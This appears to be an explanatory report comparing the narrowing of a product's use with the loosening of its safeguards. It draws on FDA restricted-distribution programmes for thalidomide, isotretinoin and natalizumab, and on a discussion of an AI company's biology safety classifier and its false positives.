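# Narrowing AI deployment instead of loosening safeguards: lessons from restricted approval in medicine and product safety

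## Weaker safeguards or narrower use: the choice and how to compare the options

Restricted approval means allowing a useful but dangerous product while limiting who may use it, for what, or under whose supervision. Regulators apply it to medicines, pesticides, airliners and driverless cars, and AI companies have begun to do something similar with their most capable models. It matters most when a safety measure hinders many legitimate users and the people in charge have to decide whether to weaken it.

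Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, an AI model it released to the public in 2026. It judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of the effect on ordinary use. The filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all fifteen from high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes.

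Anthropic's filter is a safeguard, a measure that blocks, limits or monitors dangerous use. It is also a classifier, an automated system that labels each request or answer as allowed or blocked. The giraffe question was a false positive, a legitimate request that the classifier wrongly blocked. False positives, delays, paperwork and lost access make up the friction that a safeguard imposes on legitimate users.

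### Four responses to friction

An organization whose safeguard causes too much friction can loosen the safeguard, make it more accurate, narrow the product's use, or withhold the product.

Loosening means weakening the safeguard for everyone so that it blocks less. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also some harmful ones. Improving accuracy instead means retraining the classifier to distinguish the two better, so that it blocks fewer harmless requests while still blocking the harmful ones.

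Outsiders can find it hard to tell a more accurate safeguard from a weaker one. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests handed to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Anthropic called the change an improvement, whereas Constantin (2026) called it a loosening in the headline *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. An 85% fall in these handoffs is consistent with both descriptions. To tell which is right, we would need to know the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches before and after the change. Anthropic reports verifying that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), which is much less precise than a catch rate.

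Withholding a product removes both its danger and its benefit. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the general release of Fable 5 by weeks or months, and chose to release the model with a crude one.

Narrowing keeps the safeguard and restricts who may use the product, for what, or without whose review. It takes three main forms:

- Scope restriction limits permission to certain tasks, places or conditions. Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, occasionally causes delirium, heavy sedation or coma within three hours. Only certified facilities that can watch the patient for at least three hours may give it, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a page by the US Food and Drug Administration.
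- Gated access allows use only to people or organizations that someone has vetted or certified. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive about biology.
- Human escalation sends cases that look risky or uncertain to a person for decision, as when software reads mammograms and passes the suspicious ones to a radiologist.

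The forms overlap in practice. The clinics that give the schizophrenia injection need certification, so that restriction is partly a gate. A classifier that blocks nearly all of biology also restricts scope, as with Fable 5, which at launch was in effect a model for everything except biology. An organization that starts with a small group or a narrow use and widens it as evidence accumulates is using staged deployment.

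### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows when narrowing is better than loosening. Suppose an AI model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a strict classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It misses 5 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time, because harmful requests are so rare.

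Users complain, and the company considers a loosened version that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. That version misses 20 harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 legitimate ones. The company could instead keep the strict version and exempt a group of vetted users, who account for 6,000 of the false positives and 2 of the harmful requests. Those 2 would go through unchecked, and the classifier would miss 5% of the other 98, or about 5, for a total of about 7. The number of legitimate requests blocked would fall to about 4,000.

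| Response | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier for everyone | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Loosened classifier for everyone | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Strict classifier, vetted users exempt | about 7 | about 4,000 |
| Product withheld | 0 | 999,900 |

A classifier that caught 95% and wrongly flagged only 0.1% would miss 5 and block about 1,000, so it would beat the first three rows or at least match them on blocked requests. But a company facing complaints in the week of a release seldom has such a classifier.

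The exemption lets through 13 fewer harmful requests than loosening the filter but blocks 3,000 more legitimate ones, so it is the better choice only if one missed harmful request does more damage than about 230 wrongly blocked ones. That is clearly the case for help with a biological weapon but clearly not for mild insults, so a company worried about mild insults should loosen the filter.

The result assumes that false positives are concentrated in a group the company can identify, and that this group rarely causes harm. Let *f* be the number of false positives that fall on vetted users and *h* the number of harmful requests that come from them. The exemption then blocks about 10,000 − *f* legitimate requests and misses *h* + 0.05 × (100 − *h*), or 5 + 0.95*h*, harmful ones. If vetted users account for only 600 of the false positives, the company still blocks 9,400 legitimate requests despite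 the vetting. If vetted users send 16 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 2, the exemption misses as many harmful requests as the loosened classifier does and still blocks four times as many legitimate ones. Stolen accounts and forged credentials count towards *h*, so the second assumption depends on the quality of the vetting as well as the honesty of the profession.

The anonymous test of Fable 5 slightly complicates the first assumption. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but blocked most of those on biology, chemistry and medicine. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, but the blocks were clearly concentrated by topic. The people who ask about those topics don't necessarily form a group that anyone can vet. A virologist can be vetted through an employer and a publication record, but a pupil with a question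 about giraffes has neither, and only a more accurate or looser classifier will help that pupil.

Of every million requests, the strict classifier flags about 10,100, of which 95 are harmful. Under human escalation, a reviewer would therefore read roughly 106 requests for each harmful one found. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged requests would take about 840 hours. The table also treats every harmful request as equally bad, which makes gated access look better than it is if the vetted people are the ones with the skill and the laboratory to act on an answer.

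### How US law restricts dangerous drugs

US drug law has a formal procedure for narrowing a drug's use, with a legal test for imposing restrictions and a timetable for reviewing them. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, in force since March 2008, allows the FDA to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016), an article from an advocacy group that favours the system, traces the law to the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which its maker withdrew in 2004 after it had caused heart attacks and strokes. Restrictions on single drugs are older than the law; the programme for the antipsychotic clozapine, for example, dates from 1989. Only about 4% of drugs and biologics newly approved between 2014 and 2018 came with a REMS, according to *Pragmatic applications of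 implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021).

The text of the law, the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, lists the factors that the FDA must weigh. They include how many people will take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug helps, and how bad its side effects are. The agency can impose a REMS at approval or later, when new safety information appears. A light REMS may consist of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strict kind contains "elements to assure safe use", or ETASU, of which the law names six:

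- prescribers must have particular training or experience, or hold a special certification;
- pharmacies, practitioners or clinics that dispense the drug must hold a special certification;
- patients may receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals;
- the dispenser must have evidence of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result, before handing the drug over;
- each patient must undergo certain monitoring;
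- each patient must enrol in a registry.

Certification requirements for drugs correspond to gated access for AI, and limits on the settings where a drug can be given correspond to scope restriction. Monitoring and registries exclude fewer people than these restrictions and produce more data. Prescription drugs already involve human review because a doctor has to prescribe them.

The FDA chooses which elements to require based on a drug's risks. In Huynh and colleagues' list of programmes, Sublocade, a long-acting injection for opioid addiction, required only certified dispensers, because the danger was that patients might inject it into a vein themselves. Jynarque, a kidney drug that can injure the liver, required every element except the limit on settings.

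The FDA can require ETASU only if it finds that a drug works but "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless" they apply. If the drug is already on the market without ETASU, the agency must also find that lighter measures are not enough. The legal alternative to a strict REMS is therefore withholding the drug, so the programme counts as a way of giving access. The RAPS handbook chapter *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes a description of how this changed FDA decisions, from binary to "more tiered, nuanced controls". An AI company that narrows the use of a model is often comparing it with general release instead, which makes the same restriction look like a loss.

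The company that holds or seeks a drug's approval, called the "responsible person", has the legal duty to run the REMS. It trains and certifies the doctors, enrols the pharmacies, and takes "reasonable steps" to monitor whether these customers follow the rules. If the company fails to do this, the FDA can treat the drug as misbranded and remove it from the market, and Worthy puts the civil penalties at $250,000 to $10 million.

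The law also limits how burdensome these restrictions can be. ETASU must be in proportion to the specific risk on the label and must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", with particular regard to people with life-threatening diseases and people in rural areas. Within 30 days of imposing an element, the FDA must publish an explanation of how it will reduce the risk. The manufacturer must assess the programme by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, and may propose changes at any time. The FDA can also order changes, including solely to reduce the burden on the health system. The law forbids manufacturers to use ETASU to block or delay a generic competitor. Generic companies complain that this happens anyway, because restricted distribution keeps them from buying the samples they need for testing, but Worthy rejects the charge.

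The number of programmes varies by year and by source. The FDA approved 199 between 2008 and 2011, of which 99 were still in force when the inspector general of the US health department reviewed them, according to BioCentury's *OIG questions effectiveness of REMS*. From 2011 the agency released many drugs from the requirement (145 out of 222 by Worthy's count), and in October 2015 there were 72 programmes for individual products and six that several products shared. *Generic Drug Development* (2019), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives 74 active programmes in March 2019, whereas *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) gives 61 as of September that year. Such a large difference within six months suggests that the two sources used different counting rules. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) gives 73 as of 15 January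 2025, based on the FDA's public dashboard.

The total has therefore stayed roughly level since 2015, but the early drop provides little evidence about lifting restrictions. Many early programmes consisted only of a patient leaflet or letters to doctors, and the FDA has since released most of those. Most of the remaining programmes are stricter, with ETASU in 51 of the 61 programmes in 2019 and 69 of the 73 in 2025.

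### Four measures for comparing restrictions

A drug, an airline route and an AI model have little in common, but four measures apply to all of them.

Harm prevented is the harm that would have occurred without the restriction, minus the harm that did occur. Preventing harm is the reason for having a restriction, but the amount prevented has been surprisingly hard to measure in the REMS system. HHS OIG's 2013 report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*, gives its main finding in its title. Of the 49 programmes that the inspectors could evaluate, often with limited information, seven were meeting all their goals. The lack of data is partly due to what manufacturers count. Toyserkani and colleagues (2020) reviewed the assessment plans of 18 programmes with ETASU. The median plan had 31 measures. A median of 18 concerned implementation, such as how many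 people had completed the training, and only 2.5 concerned effectiveness, which included patients' knowledge as well as their health.

Benefit lost covers the treatment, work or convenience that legitimate users go without, plus the extra effort of those who do get access. Until June 2025, US patients could receive CAR T-cell therapy, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer, only at certified centres. They had to stay within two hours' travel of the centre for four weeks and avoid driving for eight. *Eliminating REMS for CAR T-Cell Therapies* reports that some centres required patients to stay within 30 to 60 minutes, and that patients from rural areas often had to move for the duration. The FDA then ended the certification programme after concluding that the product label was enough. Patients who lived too far away and never started treatment do not appear in a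 registry, so most estimates of benefit lost are probably too low.

Leakage is use outside the permitted group or purpose. An outsider may get hold of the product, for instance by theft, or a certified insider may ignore the conditions. These need different remedies, because better locks don't stop a doctor from skipping a required blood test. Where leakage is high, the restriction still burdens careful users while the harm continues.

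The last measure is the evidence a restriction yields for relaxing or lifting it. Some restrictions produce data that later show they are no longer needed. FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* reports that the agency removed the birth-defect programmes for a whole class of drugs, the endothelin receptor antagonists, after analysing two decades of human pregnancy data. But the programmes existed to keep the drugs away from pregnant women, and if they had worked perfectly, there would have been no exposed pregnancies to study. Similarly, a total ban on a use, or a classifier that blocks a whole field, yields no evidence of what permitted use would have looked like. Staged deployment tries to avoid this problem by allowing a little use and recording it well.

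### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing harm before and after a restriction can misstate how much harm it prevented, because other things usually change in the meantime. US opioid prescribing fell while two REMS for opioids were in force, but those programmes were among many national and state efforts against the same crisis. HHS OIG's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) found that poor data had made it hard for the FDA to tell whether either programme had worked.

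Timing also tends to make a programme look more effective than it is, because regulators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary whether or not anybody acts. Changes in reporting can have the opposite effect. A new registry includes injuries that nobody recorded before, so a useful programme may seem to have made things worse.

Injuries can fall simply because fewer people use a product, which is easy to overlook. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people take a drug and 50 are injured. A restriction then cuts the number of users to 40,000, and 20 are injured. Injuries have fallen by 60%, but the risk to each user is the same. The other 60,000 people have gone without the drug or switched to something else, which may have dangers that the count leaves out. The number of injuries should therefore be reported with the number of users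 and, ideally, some record of what the others did instead.

Better comparisons use a group that the restriction did not reach, or places that adopted it at different times. Researchers can occasionally randomize, as in a trial of the agreement form that each patient must sign under the programme for the abortion drug mifepristone. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection in FDA's REMS* reports that patients who answered a knowledge survey after reading and signing the form knew no more than patients who answered it beforehand. This design removes most of the problems above, because the two groups differed only in the order of the steps. But the trial measured only knowledge, and detecting a difference in rare injuries would require far more patients.

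## Thalidomide and isotretinoin: access conditions to prevent birth defects

Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957 and soon reached dozens of other countries. By the time its makers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, it had caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Despite this history, the FDA first approved thalidomide in 1998, for a painful skin complication of leprosy. In May 2006 it also approved the drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

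The approval was less reckless than it sounds, because restrictions could in principle prevent nearly all the birth defects and leave the drug's benefit intact. Thalidomide has other side effects, but it causes birth defects only if it reaches a foetus. Most myeloma patients are too old to become pregnant, and doctors can cheaply test the rest for pregnancy before each prescription. The FDA allowed the drug's sale only under a restricted distribution programme, the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.).

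### Thalidomide under S.T.E.P.S.

Only registered doctors could prescribe thalidomide, and only registered pharmacies could dispense it. Under the plan set out in *S.T.E.P.S*, the paper that described the programme, patients watched a video and received counselling on contraception, and all agreed to fill in a confidential survey about their use of the drug. Women who could become pregnant needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting treatment and more tests during it. According to the trade magazine Baseline, patients, doctors and pharmacists also had to call an automated phone line at several points and answer questions, and a wrong answer transferred the caller to a representative of Celgene, the manufacturer. Health workers told the magazine they had never used a more restrictive system.

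The survey let staff catch problems early. Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* reports that staff contacted the patient or the prescriber when they found potentially serious noncompliance, and that 26,655 patients enrolled while the survey was mandatory. Enrolment became voluntary in 2001.

*Thalidomide use in the US*, a review of the programme's records from September 1998 to the end of 2004, covers about 124,000 patients. About 6,000 of them (5%) were women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false positives, as were most of the strict classifier's blocks in the earlier invented example. Of the other three women, one became pregnant while taking thalidomide and two were already pregnant before they received it.

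### Isotretinoin: from warnings to iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne that forms deep, inflamed nodules. Even a short exposure during pregnancy can cause malformations of the skull, ears, face, heart and brain. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, traces four decades of attempts to prevent these birth defects.

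When the FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982, it relied on the label and letters to prescribers to prevent birth defects. The manufacturer added consent forms, teaching material and surveys in 1988, and the label later recommended one-month prescriptions and two pregnancy tests before treatment. Doctors were not required to follow this advice, and many didn't. According to data that the FDA's advisers saw in 2000, 36% of women of childbearing age had not taken a pregnancy test before starting the drug.

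The System to Manage Accutane-Related Teratogenicity (SMART) followed in October 2001. Doctors were supposed to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that counselling and testing had taken place, but the pharmacist could not check that they had. Well over 90% of prescriptions had the sticker, yet about 9% of the women who reported receiving a sticker said they had not had a pregnancy test.

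iPLEDGE fully replaced SMART on March 1, 2006. Its central database issues an authorization number for each prescription, and only after the doctor and the patient have entered the required information. It is now the largest programme of its kind, with more than 20,000 prescribers, 50,000 pharmacies and 300,000 new patients a year. Before the recent changes, a patient who could become pregnant went through these steps:

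1. A certified prescriber explained the risks, ordered a first pregnancy test and enrolled the patient.
2. The patient used two forms of contraception for 30 days, or committed to abstinence.
3. At least 19 days after the first test, a certified laboratory did a second one. Patients with regular cycles took it in the first five days of their period.
4. The prescriber entered the result, confirmed the counselling and recorded the contraceptive methods. The patient logged in separately, answered questions about the risks and entered the methods too. If the two entries for the main method differed, the system withheld authorization.
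5. The pharmacist obtained the authorization number and dispensed at most 30 days' supply, which the patient had to collect within seven days of giving the test sample.
6. The patient repeated the test, the questions and the collection every month, then took a test at the end of treatment and another 30 days later.

Most patients need a single course of 15 to 20 weeks, so they go through the monthly cycle four or five times. Between March 2017 and December 2021, pharmacies dispensed only 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions without authorization.

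### Whether iPLEDGE reduced exposures

The most direct comparison of iPLEDGE with SMART comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organization in California. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) followed 8,344 patients who could become pregnant and had filled a prescription between March 2004 and February 2008. Using medical charts, they confirmed 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

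The difference was not statistically significant (P = .69), although *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* wrongly describes it as significant. Two equally effective programmes would produce a gap at least this large about 69% of the time. But the study doesn't show that iPLEDGE made no difference. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.61), so the true effect could be anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase. Reliably detecting a drop from 3.11 to 2.67 would require roughly 230,000 courses under each programme.

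Kaiser was also a difficult place to detect an effect because it had already introduced its own rule tying dispensing to a negative pregnancy test. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* evaluated that rule and found that more patients took the tests, but the rate of fetal exposure stayed about the same, at 0.21% before and 0.23% after. If the rule was still in force under SMART, Kaiser's patients were subject to one of the main parts of iPLEDGE before it began, and the switch to iPLEDGE may have had a larger effect elsewhere.

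Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies over a longer period, using the FDA's database of adverse-event reports from prescribers, consumers and manufacturers. They found 6,740 between 1997 and 2017, according to The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists ‘at unacceptable levels’*. There were 7 reports in 1997, a peak of 768 in 2006, and between 218 and 310 a year from 2011.

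Reported pregnancies peaked in iPLEDGE's first full year, probably because the programme obliges doctors to report them, though a sudden rise in actual pregnancies is possible. Voluntary reports can show that exposures still happen and roughly who is affected (the average age was about 25), but they cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many pregnancies went unreported and the database doesn't record how many women took the drug. Medical Xpress (2019) presented the series as showing that iPLEDGE had not succeeded, but such data cannot support that conclusion.

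The fall in reports after 2006 is equally weak evidence of success. Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began, according to the same review that misreported the Kaiser result, so fewer women were at risk. Contraceptive use among isotretinoin patients also rose slightly just after the launch, according to the review, but the increase did not last.

iPLEDGE has its own pregnancy registry, and the FDA used it to conclude that the programme had met its goal of preventing exposure in five consecutive reporting periods up to December 2021. The registry received 182 to 189 reports of pregnancy in each period, or 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and had obtained the drug. That is at most about a third of the Kaiser rate. Some of the gap may be real improvement since 2008. But Kaiser's researchers searched medical charts, whereas the registry depends largely on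 somebody reporting the pregnancy, and a patient who discovers one and stops treatment has little reason to do so.

The FDA described the number of pregnancies as stable, but the 184 in the last period occurred over only about nine months, which corresponds to roughly 235 in a full year. Prescribing had also grown, so the rate per prescription barely changed. We can't infer from a steady rate how many exposures there would have been under a weaker programme. The clearest evidence that the programme prevented harm is that the second pregnancy test caught 20 to 48 pregnancies per period before treatment began.

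Canada's isotretinoin programme involves much the same precautions as iPLEDGE but is voluntary, which allows a rough comparison. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a paper on media coverage of drug safety research, summarizes a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces. These patients took 102,308 courses of isotretinoin and had between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on the definition, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses. Kaiser's rate under iPLEDGE, 2.67, falls within that range. The two studies defined exposure differently and covered different populations, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the compulsory system does much better than the voluntary one.

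### The costs, and the ways around the system

Delay is the easiest burden to measure. In each reporting period, 15 to 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the seven-day window for their first prescription. They then had to wait until at least 19 days after their last pregnancy test to take another, a rule patients and doctors called the 19-day lockout. The FDA counted 173,311 such waits from March 2017 onwards. Tests during those waits found 12 pregnancies, about one for every 14,400 delayed starts, and an immediate second test might have caught some of them.

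About half of isotretinoin patients cannot become pregnant, but they have to enrol too. The FDA's reviewers defended this because a pharmacist cannot tell from a name or appearance who can become pregnant. They also wanted to keep the 30-day limit for everyone, because people share or save leftover capsules. Leftovers accounted for one to eight pregnancies per reporting period. In the year to February 2023, 72 to 78% of refused authorizations for patients who could not become pregnant occurred because a doctor had not confirmed in the database that the patient had been counselled.

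The worst disruption came when the manufacturers switched to a new software platform on December 13, 2021, after the vendor that ran much of the old system withdrew. Many user records did not transfer properly. Patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and the call centre could not cope. Pharmacies could not dispense without an authorization number, so many patients went without treatment for reasons unrelated to their risk. FDA could do little. According to the updates on its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page, it proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers replied that they could not introduce them quickly. By mid-January most users had access again, but a "significant amount of work" remained.

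Some patients have falsified their pregnancy test results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let patients test at home and report the result to their doctor. At one large institution, 15.7% of 89 patients who tested at home falsified a result. Patients in published cases sent in stock images from the internet, reused an old photograph or edited one. The database did not record where each test took place, so nobody could determine how often falsified results led to exposure during pregnancy, or compare pregnancy rates with and without home testing.

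Purchases outside the system, such as those from an unlicensed online seller, are even harder to count. They do not appear in the authorization records, so the very low rate of unauthorized dispensing applies only to certified pharmacies. The registry has a separate category for pregnancies in people who never enrolled, but the patient or a doctor would have to report the case.

### The rules in 2026

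In November 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to make the programme less burdensome. It approved the resulting changes on February 9, 2026 and planned to start them on August 8. It then moved the start to November 15, almost three years after its original decision, to allow more time to test the software (FDA, *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026). Since the pandemic, though, the agency has chosen not to enforce the laboratory rule.

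| Requirement | Earlier rule | Rule due from November 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before treatment | Second test in a certified laboratory | Both tests in a medical setting, such as a doctor's office |
| Tests during and after treatment | Certified laboratory | Home tests, if the prescriber agrees |
| Missed window for the first prescription | New test after at least 19 days | New test at once, in a medical setting |
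| Counselling of patients who cannot become pregnant | Doctor confirms it in the database every month | Doctor confirms it once, at enrolment |
| Collection by patients who cannot become pregnant | Within 30 days of the office visit | No fixed window |
| Pregnancy registry | Exposure, causes and outcome | Exposure and causes only |

The requirement in one row is stricter than before, since patients could previously take the first test anywhere. The 30-day limit remains. NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice to independent pharmacies from their trade association, reminds them that every supply still needs a new prescription and a new authorization.

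The evidence behind the changes varies in quality. The FDA removed the lockout after several years of counts showed that it caught few pregnancies. Allowing home testing is riskier. FDA reviewers advised against it in March 2023 because of the falsified results, and the agency now expects prescribers to have procedures that prevent such fraud. The registry will no longer follow pregnancies to their outcome, but its follow-up had always been poor. Of the 2,724 outcomes recorded since the programme began, 1,263 were elective terminations, 124 were live births and 919 were cases in which the registry had lost contact.

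### Why thalidomide's record looks better

Thalidomide's programme recorded three pregnancies in six years, and isotretinoin's records more than 180 a year. Most of the difference comes from the number of women at risk. About 6,000 women who could become pregnant took thalidomide in those six years, while more than 300,000 a year were taking isotretinoin by 2020.

The rates per woman are much closer. In the isotretinoin registry, about 0.4 in every 1,000 women are known to have conceived while taking the drug in each reporting period. At that rate, 6,000 women would have had two or three such pregnancies, and the thalidomide programme recorded one. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Treatment lengths also differ, and both programmes may have missed cases, so these records don't show that S.T.E.P.S. controlled its patients better than iPLEDGE does.

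The thalidomide program may have had an easier task, however. Most people with myeloma are past childbearing age, and the younger ones are seriously ill, which probably makes them less likely to conceive and more willing to put up with phone calls and surveys. Isotretinoin patients are mostly healthy teenagers and young adults who otherwise live normally during the few months of treatment. Around 60% of the reported pregnancies occur in women in their twenties.

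Both programmes also rely on contraception, which pharmacists cannot observe. A pregnancy test can keep the drug from a woman who is already pregnant, but it cannot prevent a conception a week later. In the isotretinoin registry, 62 to 72% of the pregnant women had conceived during treatment, after passing the initial tests. Monthly testing may have shortened their exposure, which had a median of 16 to 17 days where the length was known, but even a brief exposure can harm a foetus. Prescribers most often reported that the patient had not used two methods of birth control, had not remained abstinent, or had used a method that failed. Under Kaiser's own testing rule, more testing also did not reduce exposures, and the most common cause was again a failure to use two methods.

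In 2011 the chair of the FDA's advisory committee suggested that iPLEDGE might already have "maximized our ability to control people." More pharmacy checks would probably add little, but the choice of contraceptive might matter more. iPLEDGE patients most often choose abstinence, followed by the pill with condoms, and both options depend on what the patient does from day to day. Intrauterine devices and implants work without daily effort, and fewer than 1% of users become pregnant in the first year. The FDA's reviewers wrote that patients on drugs like isotretinoin should ideally use methods this reliable, but they recommended no change to the contraception rules.

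## Natalizumab and fast-acting fentanyl: one restriction enforced, one widely breached

Natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, is easier to control than isotretinoin because patients never take it home. They receive it by drip every four weeks, and a nurse can question them each time. Patients did take home fast-acting fentanyl, a group of opioid painkillers 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine, as lozenges, tablets and sprays. The FDA put both under strict REMS programmes that required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, but thousands of patients still got fentanyl through its programme even though any dose could be fatal to them.

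### Natalizumab under TOUCH

The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, and its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew it in February 2005. Three patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and two of them had died, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*. PML is a brain infection with the JC virus. At least half of adults carry the virus without symptoms, but it can become dangerous in people with suppressed immune systems. PML kills about 20% of patients and leaves 40% of the survivors seriously disabled, according to *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason*.

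A review of everyone who had taken natalizumab in trials found no further cases, and the FDA let the drug return in mid-2006. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites a comparison in which 39% of patients on natalizumab showed no sign of active disease after two years, compared with 22% on fingolimod, another multiple sclerosis drug.

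Natalizumab was allowed to return only under a programme called TOUCH (Tysabri Outreach: Unified Commitment to Health). Only enrolled doctors may prescribe the drug, only enrolled patients may receive it, and only authorized pharmacies and infusion centres may supply and give it. Before each infusion, a nurse confirms that the patient is still authorized and goes through a checklist of questions about new or worsening trouble with thinking, eyesight, balance or strength, and about illnesses or drugs that weaken the immune system. If an answer raises concern, the nurse calls the prescriber before starting the drip. The centre sends the completed checklist to the company. The prescriber checks the patient at three months, at six months and every six months after that, and must report cases of PML, other serious infections and deaths.

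These rules are hard to get round because patients can receive the drug only at a certified centre. In *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022), one patient said they could not get infusions without changing doctors because their own doctor had not enrolled.

### What TOUCH taught and what it prevented

When natalizumab returned, doctors knew that it could cause PML but had little idea who would get it. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) separated patients by whether they had antibodies to the JC virus (a sign of past infection), had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Patients with all three risk factors had a risk of about 11 per 1,000. For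 patients without antibodies, the risk was 0.09 per 1,000 or less, over a hundred times lower.

The estimates drew on reports since the drug went on sale, clinical studies and a Swedish registry. By the end of February 2012, there had been 212 confirmed cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. Bloomgren and colleagues had blood samples taken before diagnosis from only 54 of the people with PML, all of whom had antibodies. A rough calculation shows how so few samples can support such a low figure. If a 55th sample had tested negative, that rate of one in 55 would imply about four cases without antibodies among the 212. In a study that Glenn and colleagues cite, 56.3% of 3,180 patients had antibodies before treatment, so perhaps 43,500 of the 99,571 had none. Four cases among 43,500 people is 0.09 per 1,000.

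TOUCH could not have produced this result alone because it required no blood test, so the antibody results had to come from samples collected for research. TOUCH does show how many Americans take the drug and for how long, and a neurologist quoted in *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) valued it for that reason.

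Doctors have since refined the risk groups by measuring antibody levels. Glenn and colleagues give a risk of 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative and 1 in 855 for those with a high level, rising to 1 in 113 after two to four years of treatment. In one study, 10.9% of patients who started without antibodies developed them during treatment, which is why doctors are advised to repeat the test about every six months. Infusions every five or six weeks are also associated with a lower risk than the usual infusions every four weeks.

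It is much less clear how many infections TOUCH prevented. Confirmed cases rose from 42 by March 2010 to 566 by June 2015, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. Cases per 1,000 patients ever treated also rose, from 1.2 in April 2011 (FDA figures reported by the medical news site MDedge) to 4.22 in June 2016. Some increase was likely under any programme, because the risk grows with time on the drug and many patients took it for years. By February 2024 the rate had fallen to 3.43. A cumulative rate can fall only if patients added later have had proportionally fewer cases than earlier ones. Antibody testing may have helped, but the newer patients have also had less time to fall ill. These figures are also worldwide, while TOUCH operates only in the United States.

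The checklist cannot prevent the infection, but it may still limit the damage, since stopping the drug lets the immune system recover. However, patients do best if doctors find PML before symptoms appear, which requires brain scans.

TOUCH also doesn't require doctors to order the antibody test, which is now the most informative precaution, although it has them record each patient's antibody status every six months. Avasarala, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, call this a loophole and report patients who stayed in the programme without a test. They did not know whether any of the 635 people who had developed PML by then had gone untested. So TOUCH strictly enforces enrolment, but enrolled doctors can treat patients whose risk is high or unmeasured.

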